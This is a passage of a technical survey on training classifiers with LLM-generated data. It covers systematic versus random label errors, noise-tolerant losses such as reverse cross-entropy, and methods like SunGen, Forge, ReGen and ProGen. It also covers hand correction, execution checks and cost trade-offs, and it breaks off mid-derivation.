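If the error rate η depends on the text x, the same algebra gives (1 − 2η(x))(p(x) − ½). The student then learns the wrong answer wherever η(x) is above one half, regardless of the average error rate and even if the rest of the batch has no errors.

In this example, 200 of 1,000 generated film reviews are sarcastic and condemn the film in words of praise. Both columns below have 200 wrong labels. The ideal student assumed here learns the most common label for each kind of review.

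| | Errors scattered | Errors all on sarcastic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on sarcastic reviews | about 40 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Wrong labels on other reviews | about 160 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Student's accuracy on real sarcastic reviews | 100% | 0% |
| Student's accuracy on other real reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Student's score on held-back synthetic reviews | about 80% | 100% |

The synthetic score ranks the two students in the wrong order. Generating another 100,000 reviews would help a real student average out the scattered errors, but it would only reinforce the sarcasm error. How much that error matters depends on how common sarcasm is in the reviews the student is used on. If 2% of them are sarcastic, the student loses 2 points of overall accuracy, which could easily go unnoticed in a test on 200 real reviews.

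Weak prompts and gaps in the generator's knowledge both tend to produce errors that repeat across the data. A generator usually resolves an ambiguous prompt the same way each time, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs, so it mislabels the same kind of borderline text throughout the batch. A gap in its knowledge also persists from one request to the next, so it may repeatedly give a rare disease the signs of the same common one. Scattered errors are more likely to come from the randomness of sampling.

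Papers differ in what they call "systematic" and "random" error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves "systematic" for errors caused by ambiguity in the task, which fits weak prompts, but counts errors from a labeller's lack of expertise as random. When the concern is the effect on a student model, it makes more sense to call errors from ignorance systematic whenever the same mistake recurs on the same kind of text.

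The clearest comparison of random and systematic label errors comes from Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a classifier on 2,818 examples written by Qwen3.8-27B, mostly messages to sort by topic, department or urgency. The classifier was right on 86.9% of new examples from the same generator. Replacing 10% of the training labels at random made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option the classifier was most likely to confuse with the right one, such as labelling questions about logging in as questions about passwords.

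Even in that experiment, about four in five login questions kept the right label, so a student with unlimited data would have learned the right boundary. Errors with a pattern can therefore do extra damage well before they form a majority. Khan and Misri ran each condition once, and they chose the confusable options from mistakes on the test examples, which may exaggerate the difference.

Zhu and colleagues found a larger but less controlled contrast. Keyword rules labeled their Hausa news headlines, for example marking a headline as about Africa if it named an African country or capital. About half the labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. The Hausa set had only 2,045 training examples, against 108,000 for the English news articles, so its size must explain part of the drop. But BERT also learned the rules' mistakes at about the same rate as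 the correct labels, while the random errors in the English set were much harder to fit.

### A loss function that tolerates wrong labels

Training adjusts a student to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the stated labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the stated label. This loss has no upper limit, so a mislabelled example can have a very large loss when the student correctly gives its label a low probability.

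Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a bounded alternative. Written out in full, cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the student's probability for label k, and qₖ is 1 for the stated label and 0 for the others. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two:

−Σ pₖ log qₖ

For the stated label, log 1 is 0, so that term disappears. For every other label, log 0 is minus infinity, which Wang and colleagues replace with a negative constant A. The student's probabilities for the other labels sum to 1 − p, so the loss is −A(1 − p). With A = −4, the value used in their main experiments, the two losses compare as follows.

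| p for the stated label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.96 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 4.00 |

The slopes differ even more than the values. As p increases, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1/p, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01, while reverse cross-entropy falls at a constant rate of 4. Training on cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to the examples that the model fits worst, including the mislabelled ones.

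With two labels, it is easy to see why this loss tolerates random flips. The losses for the two possible labels always add up to −A(1 − p) − Ap = −A. If a student's average loss on the right labels is R, its average loss after flipping a share η of them is

(1 − η)R + η(−A − R) = (1 − 2η)R − Aη

The factor 1 − 2η appears again. It is positive when η is below one half, so the student with the lowest loss on the flipped labels also has the lowest loss on the correct labels. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its losses on the two possible labels do not add up to a constant.

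Reverse cross-entropy makes training slow when used alone, so Wang and colleagues add it to ordinary cross-entropy. In a test on ten kinds of pictures, with 40% of the labels replaced at random, the combination raised accuracy from 78.70% to 85.34%. When the errors followed fixed patterns, such as swapping cats and dogs, it raised accuracy only from 78.51% to 80.64%.

### SunGen

Gao, Pi and colleagues use reverse cross-entropy for a different purpose in SunGen, their method for cleaning ZeroGen-style data. They use it to weight each synthetic example without any real labels.

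1. Give every synthetic example a weight of 0.5.
2. Train a small student with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
3. Measure the student's reverse cross-entropy on a separate set of synthetic examples.
4. Estimate how each weight affected that result. Raise the weights of examples that helped and lower the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 50 rounds in all, then draw a training set that favours examples with high weights.

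Step 3 needs the tolerant loss because the synthetic examples used for checking also contain wrong labels. When step 3 used ordinary cross-entropy, an LSTM (a small network without pretraining) reached 74.05% accuracy on IMDb, barely above the 71.52% it reached without reweighting. With the tolerant loss, reverse cross-entropy, it reached 84.10%. When Gao and colleagues checked against 1,000 real reviews instead, it reached 82.34%, so checking against synthetic examples did not lower accuracy on this task.

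The table gives DistilBERT's accuracy on five of the eight tasks. GPT2-XL wrote 200,000 synthetic examples for each task, while the real training sets had between 8,000 and 560,000 examples.

| Task | Synthetic, unweighted | SunGen | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 84.28 | 89.38 | 87.24 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 87.58 | 89.19 | 95.42 |
| Fact or opinion (Subj) | 80.45 | 83.25 | 95.95 |
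| News topic, 4 classes (AGNews) | 76.48 | 80.49 | 94.51 |
| Subject of an article, 14 classes (DBpedia) | 79.32 | 82.67 | 99.14 |

Across all eight tasks, SunGen raised DistilBERT's average from 83.20% to 86.00% and the LSTM's from 74.35% to 81.61%. Gao and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT gained less because pretraining had already made it more resistant to wrong labels. On IMDb, an LSTM scored higher when trained on 20,000 selected reviews (79.96%) than on a million unselected ones (78.29%).

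On IMDb, most of the examples to which SunGen gave the lowest weights were mislabeled. A classifier trained on real reviews agreed with only 4.57% of the labels on the 10,000 lowest-weighted examples. On Yelp it agreed with 44.66%, so SunGen also gave low weights to many examples whose labels were probably right. Gao and colleagues argue that correctly labeled examples can be redundant or too easy, which would explain why the student models improved even though the share of correct labels on Yelp fell slightly after selection.

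However, SunGen closed only about a fifth of the accuracy gap with real data on the fact-or-opinion, news-topic and DBpedia tasks. The rest of the gap could come from a narrow range of examples or from errors that run through the whole set, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Errors that the whole set shares

Gao and colleagues set out a proof that reverse cross-entropy tolerates errors when the error rate varies between texts. The proof requires the error rate η(x) to be below (k − 1)/k for every text x, where k is the number of labels. With two labels, the rate must be below one half for every text. If every sarcastic review has the wrong label, η(x) is 1 and the factor 1 − 2η(x) is −1, so the loss on those reviews is lowest for a student that gets them all wrong.

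SunGen has the same limit because its checking set comes from the same generator. It also assumes that some set of weights could turn the synthetic distribution into the real one. If the batch contains no correctly labelled sarcastic reviews, SunGen has none to give more weight to. If it contains only a few, reweighting might even make the trained model worse. Suppose 190 of the 200 sarcastic reviews are labelled "positive" and ten are labelled "negative". Training on the ten would raise the loss on the checking set, so SunGen would tend to lower their weights and remove the only evidence of the mistake. The same risk applies to ProGen, which uses reverse cross-entropy to choose demonstrations for its next batch.

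Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had large language models mark names and technical terms in four collections of text, then trained small student models on those labels. The students' F1 scores stayed within about 3 points of the labelling model's own. On OntoNotes, the labelling model scored 66.2 and the student 65.5, while a student trained on human labels reached 82.0. Four established alternatives to cross-entropy, most of them designed to handle wrong labels, changed the average score on each collection by less than one point.

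Merdjanovska and colleagues did better by ignoring suspicious labels of one type at a time, such as names that the labelling model had probably missed. This gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the best type to target depended on which error was most common, and finding that out takes some clean labels. When they used the human labels to remove every wrong label in one collection, the student model did almost as well as with clean data. The hard part is finding the errors, since the student performs well enough without the examples that contain them.

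### Unstable predictions and an early plateau

Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) had two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, label real texts. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, five times on each set of labels and counted how many predictions stayed the same in all five runs.

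| Task | Accuracy: human labels | Accuracy: 3B labels | Accuracy: 7B labels | Unchanged: human labels | Unchanged: 3B labels | Unchanged: 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.84 | 93.33 | 92.95 | 90.00 | 89.68 | 86.56 |
| Product categories | 96.26 | 66.05 | 92.74 | 95.24 | 70.14 | 69.35 |
| Political stance | 83.56 | 66.02 | 71.51 | 82.04 | 50.00 | 30.45 |
| Toxic tweets | 91.13 | 86.86 | 83.89 | 88.50 | 47.39 | 77.49 |

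On product categories, the larger model's labels lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, but nearly a third of the predictions changed when the classifier was retrained, compared with one in twenty for human labels. Using a larger labelling model made predictions more stable on toxic tweets but less stable on political stance. Part of the instability may come from the shrinking margins in the flip-rate derivation. Wrong labels push the student's probabilities towards one half, where small differences between runs can change the answer.

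Lu and Smith also report that accuracy levels off earlier with model-written labels than with human ones. They explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

error ≈ KL(P‖P_S) + E[KL(P_S‖P̂)]

Here P is the true distribution of labels for a text, P_S is the labelling model's, and P̂ is the student's. More training data reduces the second term but not the first. This argument is right about probabilities but does not by itself explain a plateau in accuracy. If the labelling model flips 20% of clear-cut labels at random, the first term stays at log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, but the student can still choose the right label every time. Accuracy suffers permanently only if wrong labels outnumber right ones on some kind of text. Lu and Smith have evidence of this pattern. When they read the errors, they found that both the labelling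 model and RoBERTa did consistently worse on rare classes.

To filter the labels, they ranked them by the labelling model's entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options, and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% with human labels. Even so, the reported accuracy fell slightly on every task except film reviews. A model can be confident in a systematic error, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to where such errors are.

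Asking the 7B model for each label several times, with different demonstrations, worked much better. Lu and Smith substituted human labels for those that changed, and accuracy rose to 95.14% on product categories and 81.58% on political stance. Stability on both tasks returned to about the level of human labels. They call the remedy partial and note the cost of repeated labelling. The method would also miss any mistake the model makes regardless of the demonstrations.

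### Whether synthetic data strengthens shortcuts

A student can also learn a bad rule from examples whose labels are all correct. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

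Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected synthetic data to strengthen this shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, a large human-written dataset for the task, and had it write 1.8 million new examples. They then took six student models that had been trained on anywhere from none to all of the real examples, and trained them further on up to 73,080 synthetic or real ones. They predicted that the synthetic data would raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS, a test built to expose such shortcuts.

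Of the six students, only the one that had started with 20,000 real examples clearly showed that pattern. Further training on real data usually gave better HANS scores than further training on synthetic data, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected. They concluded that the results did not fully support their hypothesis.

Zhang and Pavlick's counts help explain the null result. Pairs with complete word overlap were about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, but they were more common under all three labels. Of these pairs, 92% were labelled "follows" in the synthetic data and 90% in the real data, so the shortcut was only slightly more reliable for a student trained on the synthetic data. When the researchers selected synthetic examples so that every "follows" pair had complete overlap and no other pair did, the student's accuracy on the HANS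 pairs where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

The null result comes from a generator fine-tuned on nearly 400,000 human-written examples, which had learned the task about as well as fine-tuning allows. It therefore provides little evidence about a generator working from a vague description or in a language it has barely learned.

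## Repairing the first batch

Training methods that tolerate wrong labels cannot correct a mistake repeated throughout a batch, because they add no information about the task. A repair has to add information the generator lacked, such as facts, vocabulary, examples of how people apply the labels, a reader's judgement of individual texts, or the result of running a program.

### Making the prompt convey the task

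The easiest way to repair a weak prompt is to add a few real labelled texts, which helped on nine of the ten tasks that Li, Zhu and colleagues tested. The choice of texts also matters. *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for the input examples that produce the most useful synthetic data for a given classifier. This search takes far more computation than picking examples at random, and it needs real labelled data to measure the improvement. Examples fail when the model cannot infer the labelling rule from a few texts, as with the sarcastic headlines whose label depended on the publisher.

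If the examples are too much alike, a list of attributes to vary is more useful. Instead of asking for a negative product review a thousand times, an engineer can list 10 products, 8 complaints, 3 lengths and 4 styles, which combine into 960 prompts. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) found that models trained on data from such prompts outperformed those trained on data from prompts that named only the label. The varied prompts matched the plain ones' performance at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT. Data from the plain prompts also had a marked regional bias, which a list of places could help to correct. But a list covers only what its author thought of, and it does not define the boundaries between labels.

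Written rules can explain that, and the best source of rules is the mistakes in the first batch. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a tool for writing rules this way and tested it on prompts for moderating online comments. The tool proposes comments that the current prompt probably handles badly. When the model gets one wrong, the user explains why, labels a few similar comments and revises the prompt.

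Sixteen university students each spent up to ten minutes with this tool and ten with a plain prompt editor. They then labelled 20 real comments according to the policy they had in mind. The model's decisions matched their labels with an F1 of 0.69 when it used prompts written with the tool and 0.56 when it used prompts written with the editor. Both kinds of prompt contained about three policy statements, but nine students included concrete examples with the tool, compared with two with the editor. So examples and exceptions probably helped more than additional rules would have.

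The gains from revision shrink quickly. In a simulation with invented users, accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after one round of revision, then took six more rounds to reach 0.591. Lee and Kahng explain that the remaining errors lie near subtle boundaries between categories. Their prompts classify text rather than generate it, but a prompt for generating text needs to explain the same boundaries.

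A model can also write the rules. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the patterns found in misclassified examples, grouped by label, and asks for a new rule when no existing rule applies. This saves the engineer time but still requires correct labels to identify the misclassified examples.

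### Using failures to choose new examples

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, September 2026) introduced Forge, a system that uses each mistake both to revise the prompt and to decide which examples to write next.

1. Run the current prompt on a small sample of labelled training examples.
2. Have a second model revise the prompt in response to the mistakes, and keep the revision if it scores higher on the same sample.
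3. Group the mistakes by their underlying cause.
4. When the score on a separate labelled validation set stops improving, write new training examples aimed at those causes.
5. Have another agent check the new examples, add the ones that pass, and continue from step 1.

In one run, the model answered a question with "Michael J. Fox" when the dataset's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded the cause as using the wrong form of a name, and wrote four kinds of example about that error. A positive example was a question about another actor's full name. In a negative example, the question was about an actress's professional name, so her full name would be wrong. A boundary example kept the original clues but changed the question to the name Fox uses professionally, and a stress example mentioned other people named Prince alongside the musician. Weak prompts rarely produce the negative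 and boundary cases, which show a student where a rule stops applying.

Yuan and Qian added the parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the average score on eight benchmarks, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doing the tasks and GPT-5.5 revising the prompts.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.66 |
| With prompt revision | 64.17 |
| With new examples based on random training examples | 62.38 |
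| With new examples based on recorded failures | 68.24 |
| With the four kinds of example | 72.18 |

Adding examples without regard to the failures made the result slightly worse. The new examples also helped when training a model's parameters. On three benchmarks, adding them to the original data raised scores by 4 to 8 points after the same number of steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. However, the comparison did not include adding an equal number of other synthetic examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

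Forge needs labelled examples for both training and validation, so it can extend a small real dataset but not replace one. It also learns the dataset's conventions, even arbitrary ones. Most people would accept "Michael J. Fox" as an answer, and if an engineer's users would too, the engineer should correct the test instead of the prompt.

### Supplying missing knowledge

More examples and clearer rules help less when the generator knows little about the subject or language. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* tested such measures in eleven languages. Four generators wrote 100 examples per label, using combinations of three aids: a description of each label, ten demonstrations per label, and revision, in which the generator rejects its own bad examples. The table shows the student's average F1 across the languages.

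| Training data | Intent | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label description only | 82.53 | 69.64 | 64.35 |
| English demonstrations and revision | 84.77 | 73.72 | 65.96 |
| Demonstrations in the target language | 85.25 | 72.15 | 68.77 |
| Target-language demonstrations and revision | 86.72 | 74.07 | 71.63 |
| All three aids, with target-language demonstrations | 87.74 | 73.04 | 68.57 |
| Real data | 92.76 | 84.02 | 78.32 |

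The best combination came within about 5 points of real data on intent recognition, but the gap was 10 points on topics and nearly 7 on sentiment. Good prompting also made up for much of a generator's smaller size. With the best strategy for each, Llama-3 8B trailed real data by 6.8 points on average and Llama-3 70B by 5.6.

Revision adds no outside knowledge, and a generator cannot detect errors caused by gaps in its own knowledge. It still helped because many errors were easy to detect, such as text in the wrong language or only loosely connected to the label. But it can be wasteful, as when Gemma-3 4B rejected up to 65% of its Welsh examples for topic classification. Llama-3 70B rejected less than 1% of its topic examples across all the languages, but a low rejection rate may mean either that the examples are good or that the model accepts bad ones.

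Label descriptions sometimes made results worse. Adding them to target-language demonstrations and revision lowered the Welsh sentiment score from 54.41 to 37.15. Llama-3 70B had written the descriptions from English examples, and the sentiment datasets differed in subject and style between languages, so the descriptions may not have fitted the Welsh texts.

Reference material can add what the generator never learned. According to Sinanta and colleagues, word lists and dictionaries exist for about 70% of the world's languages, far more than have text on Wikipedia or Common Crawl. For each new text, their method puts 300 dictionary words with English translations into the prompt. Thirty come from the 500 most common words, and the rest are less common words related to one topic, so that the words can plausibly appear together. The prompt also contains three texts by a native speaker, each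 with the list of words the writer had to choose from, to show that words that don't fit can be left out.

The table shows native speakers' average fluency ratings, out of 5, for sentences of about 15 words.

| Language | Topic and length only | With human-written texts | With texts and dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
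| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

The dictionary words improved the text in the three languages where the models were weakest, but made it worse in Vietnamese and Javanese. The Vietnamese dictionary included uncommon words and lacked some everyday ones, and the Javanese dictionary recorded a different dialect from the annotator's. A model that already writes a language well can therefore do worse when a prompt steers it towards words from a poor dictionary.

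In Hitu, the share of words missing from the dictionary also fell, from 61% with human-written texts alone to 6% with the dictionary added. This is weaker evidence than the fluency ratings, because the generator drew its words from the same dictionary that the researchers used to score it. Even with the dictionary, Hitu sentences scored below 3 out of 5, and Sinanta and colleagues did not train a student on any of the output. Where a dictionary exists, the method needs few other resources. Each native speaker wrote only 40 sentences and 5 paragraphs, and the main running cost is the longer prompts.

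### Retrieving real text

Another way round thin coverage is to stop writing the examples and look for them in existing text. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *ReGen*, built training sets for classification from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, none of which had task labels. They first trained a small model, the retriever, to turn texts into lists of numbers, so that two sentences from the same document would get similar lists. The relevance of a document d to a query q is then the product of their lists, multiplied entry by entry and added up:

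f(q, d) = R(q) · R(d)

The method has five steps.

1. Write a short query for each label, such as "It was great" for positive reviews.
2. Retrieve the 100 most relevant documents for each query and give them that label.
3. Train a classifier on the retrieved documents.
4. Add each retrieved document to its label's query and search again, so that a search for "sports" can go on to find articles about particular sports.
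5. Discard any new document that the classifier labels differently, then retrain the classifier on the rest.

Yu and colleagues ran three rounds of retrieval and saw no significant gain from more rounds. They compared ReGen with SuperGen, which writes its examples, and with a method that mines the same text using fixed word patterns. The table shows student scores on six of their nine tasks.

| Task | SuperGen | Pattern mining | ReGen |
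|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, 4 classes (AG News) | 77.4 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| News topic, 9 classes (NYT) | 53.9 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Subject of an article, 14 classes (DBpedia) | 66.5 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| Topic of a web question, 10 classes (Yahoo) | 40.8 | 57.0 | 59.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 85.8 | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 93.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |

Retrieval made little difference on reviews but a large difference on topics. By an automatic measure, 86.0% of ReGen's topic labels were correct, compared with 62.6% of SuperGen's. ReGen's texts were also much less repetitive. ReGen took 38 hours for all the tasks, including 23 hours of one-time retriever training, while SuperGen took 104 hours. SuperGen generated its texts with CTRL, a language model from 2019. A current model would probably write better topic examples.

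The collection also suited these tasks unusually well, since it contained both news and reviews. ReGen did better when the text it searched resembled the task. Yu and colleagues suggest using PubMed, a database of medical papers, for biomedical topics, but they acknowledge that retrieval is difficult in languages where even unlabelled text is scarce. Retrieval also does not solve the problem of a weak prompt, because the query still has to express the label, and a search for "sarcastic" would mostly find articles about sarcasm rather than sarcastic writing.

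### Correcting labels by hand

If the texts are good but many labels are wrong, a person can read the texts and correct the labels. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested how much this helps. They used GPT-3 to write about 5,600 texts for each of eight tasks, including recognising clickbait headlines, emotions in tweets and the role of a sentence in a medical paper. They then trained BERT on each set.

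They tried two ways to make the texts more varied. One was to raise the temperature T, which changes each word's probability p to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

If one word is four times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 100 times as probable at 0.3 and 2.9 times as probable at 1.3. The other method, logit suppression, lowered the probability of the 100 words or word fragments that had appeared most often so far. Both methods increased variety and usually reduced the share of correct labels.

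Correcting every label in the sets made with both methods raised the students' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on average. The gain depended on how varied the texts were. Chung and colleagues' figures imply the following gains over uncorrected texts written at a temperature of 0.3 without suppression.

| Texts | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3, no suppression | 0 | +6.0 |
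| Temperature 1.3, with suppression | +9.4 | +23.8 |

So it makes sense to generate varied text and then correct it, because correct labels on repetitive text are worth much less.

Nobody wants to read 5,600 texts for each task, so Chung and colleagues also tried correcting samples of 90, 180 or 270. They used each sample to train a simple classifier for every label, which then scored the unread texts. A label's final score combined this classifier's confidence, c, with whether GPT-3 had been asked for that label:

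score = 0.3 × (1 if requested, otherwise 0) + 0.7 × c

The highest-scoring label replaced the original. With two labels, a label changes only if the classifiers' score for the other label exceeds their score for the original by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which protects the original labels from small classifier errors. With 180 texts inspected, student models trained on the varied sets outperformed GPT-3 classifying the texts itself with up to 18 examples in the prompt. Labelling 180 texts takes an hour and a half at half a minute each.

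That result is an average, and it varied by task. On film reviews, where nearly all the labels were already correct, the classifiers sometimes introduced errors and lowered accuracy. On the three tasks with five or more labels, most of the gain came only after correcting every text, probably because 180 examples are too few to learn that many labels. On a grammar task with two labels, about half of GPT-3's labels were wrong, which is no better than chance.

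People corrected only the labels for irrelevant texts. For the rest, Chung and colleagues simulated a human reader with a classifier trained on real data for each task, except on film reviews, where GPT-3 did the labelling. Someone who had such a classifier would not need synthetic data. The classifiers had also learned the habits of the original annotators, which a new reader would not know, so real corrections might help less than the simulated ones.

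Removing irrelevant texts had no consistent effect on the students' accuracy. One of the researchers read 360 texts per task and found that 20.6% of the emotion tweets fitted no label, compared with less than 4% of the texts for each other task. Classifiers trained on these judgements then removed similar texts from the rest of each set. Chung and colleagues suspect that the filter also removed useful texts near the boundary between labels. People can edit such texts instead of deleting them, although editing takes longer than choosing a label. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this approach for the first texts in a larger synthetic set.

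### Checking code and mathematics by execution

When the examples are programs, a computer can do some of the checking. The simplest check is to compile the program, which would have caught about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit. A stronger check runs the program on test inputs and keeps it only if every output is right. Both checks add information that does not depend on the generator's evaluation of its own output, and they take very little computation per example once the tests exist.

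Passing the tests shows only that the program is right on those inputs. If a faulty program gives the wrong output on a share e of possible inputs, it passes m randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − e)^m

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing 10 tests and an 8% chance of passing 50. Rare cases, such as an empty list, need their own tests because random inputs seldom include them.

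Tests also cannot catch a misunderstanding that is built into them. In Richter and Papadakis's ambiguous list exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed that decimals counted. If it had also written the tests, it would probably have made the same assumption, and the wrong program would have passed. Someone who knows the intended behaviour therefore needs to write the tests. Even then, the tests don't show whether the examples are varied or whether the written request describes the program that passed.

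Formal mathematics has the same gap. In a proof language such as Lean, a computer checks that a statement is well formed and that each step of a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the English one. For example, the statement that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor might be mistranslated as the weaker claim that some whole number has one. The formal version would compile, and even a correct proof of it would not reveal the mistake.

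In *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 started from 17,000 correct pairs of English and formal statements and wrote 70,000 formal versions with deliberate errors in meaning. About 56,000 of them, or 80%, still compiled. Accidental errors might be easier for a compiler to catch, because the model was trying to make these mistakes plausible. But a person, or at least a separate model, still needs to check the meaning of a dataset that has only passed a compiler.

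### Repairing the data or collecting real examples

All this work costs money that could pay for human data instead. Ashok and May compared the two for fact checking and for answering questions about a passage. They kept the training set the same size and replaced human examples with synthetic ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot of harm. In sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably improved on purely synthetic data. Synthetic data also did worse than human data when the test came from a different dataset than the training examples, so the advantage of human data did not come only from matching the test's quirks.

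They then estimated how many synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. They did this by fitting a curve to the student's score y after training on x synthetic examples:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

On this curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the dataset, so matching even a modest improvement can take a huge number of examples. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average estimate was 17,671 synthetic examples, or about 88 for each human one. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the median was only 237, close to one for one. The number of synthetic examples needed to match a human one therefore depends on the task, so a single figure is not much use for budgeting.

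The price of real examples varies just as much. Suppose a task has two labels, and a repair takes an engineer eight hours at $50 an hour. Generation costs $20, and someone checks 200 texts from each of three successive batches. These prices, like the others in the table, are invented.

| | Customer emails | Rare-disease case notes |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining one real text | free, already on file | $6 |
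| Labelling or checking one text | $0.20 | $4 |
| Checking 600 generated texts | $120 | $2,400 |
| Engineer and generation | $420 | $420 |
| Total cost of the repair | $540 | $2,820 |
| Real labelled examples for the same money | 2,700 | 282 |

Yu and colleagues found that training on a ReGen dataset worked about as well as training on 128 to 256 labelled documents per class, or 256 to 512 in total for two classes. The equivalent number could be higher or lower for another task, but 2,700 real emails are so far above that range that the company should label its own emails and skip the repair. For the case notes, 282 real examples are near the bottom of the range, so the choice is close. A mixture is probably best there, with perhaps 125 real notes for $1,250 and the rest of the money spent on generating more from a medical database.

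Synthetic data is most useful when real examples are few. Nadăs and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3.5 in which adding synthetic examples to 100 real ones gave gains of 3% to 26%, with smaller gains as the amount of real data grew. Li, Bonatti and colleagues recommend training on real and synthetic data together. Whatever the budget, the first 200 or so real examples should go into a test set, because an engineer needs one to tell whether a repair has worked.

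## Generating in rounds: how faults in the first examples spread

Even after repair, a first batch is usually too small to train on, so the next step is to have the generator write more examples like the good ones. Any fault in those examples can then spread to the new ones. ProGen is a useful case because its generator, GPT2-XL, keeps the same parameters throughout, and earlier rounds affect it only through a handful of demonstrations in the prompt.

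### The ProGen loop

For film reviews, the method of Ye and colleagues works as follows.

1. Have the generator write a validation set from the plain prompt, with the label set in advance as in ZeroGen.
2. Generate 1,000 training examples. In the first round, the prompt contains no demonstrations.
3. Add them to the training set and train a student on everything generated so far.
4. Sample up to 10,000 training examples and estimate how much each one helps the student on the validation set.
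5. Keep the 50 most helpful as a pool of demonstrations.
6. Go back to step 2, now placing demonstrations from the pool before each request. Stop after 100 rounds, with 100,000 examples.

Ye and colleagues used demonstrations only half the time, because constant use made the texts too similar. Up to eight demonstrations in a prompt improved the results, but adding more did not always help. The best format showed only reviews with the requested label and left out the label itself. A full run took 28 hours on average on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

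No step uses a human label. The generator writes the validation set only once, before anyone knows whether the prompt works, and all 100 rounds use that set to determine which examples count as helpful.

### Scoring an example by its influence

Retraining the student without each example in turn would work for step 4, but it would take 10,000 training runs per round. ProGen instead uses an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight.

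Let θ̂ be the student's parameters after training and L(z, θ) its loss on an example z. If z gets a small extra weight ε, training leads to the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero. Near θ̂, the slope of the average loss is roughly H(θ − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Setting H(θ − θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) to zero gives the change in the parameters:

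θ − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this by the slope of the validation loss L′, and dividing by ε, gives the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇L′(D_val, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A negative score means that extra weight on z would lower the validation loss, so ProGen keeps the 50 examples with the lowest scores. For example, if the model has one parameter, the validation loss has a slope of 0.5, the loss on z has a slope of 2, and H = 4, then the score is −0.5 × 2/4 = −0.25, so z is helpful. For L′, Ye and colleagues use reverse cross-entropy, which is less sensitive to scattered wrong labels than ordinary cross-entropy.

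The formula depends on the validation labels, and a simple student shows what happens when they are wrong. Suppose the student represents each text as a list of numbers x and predicts a probability p that it is positive. Let y be 1 if the stated label is positive and 0 if it is negative. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is then (p − y)x. Leaving out H, the score of a training example (x, y) against a validation example (x′, y′) is

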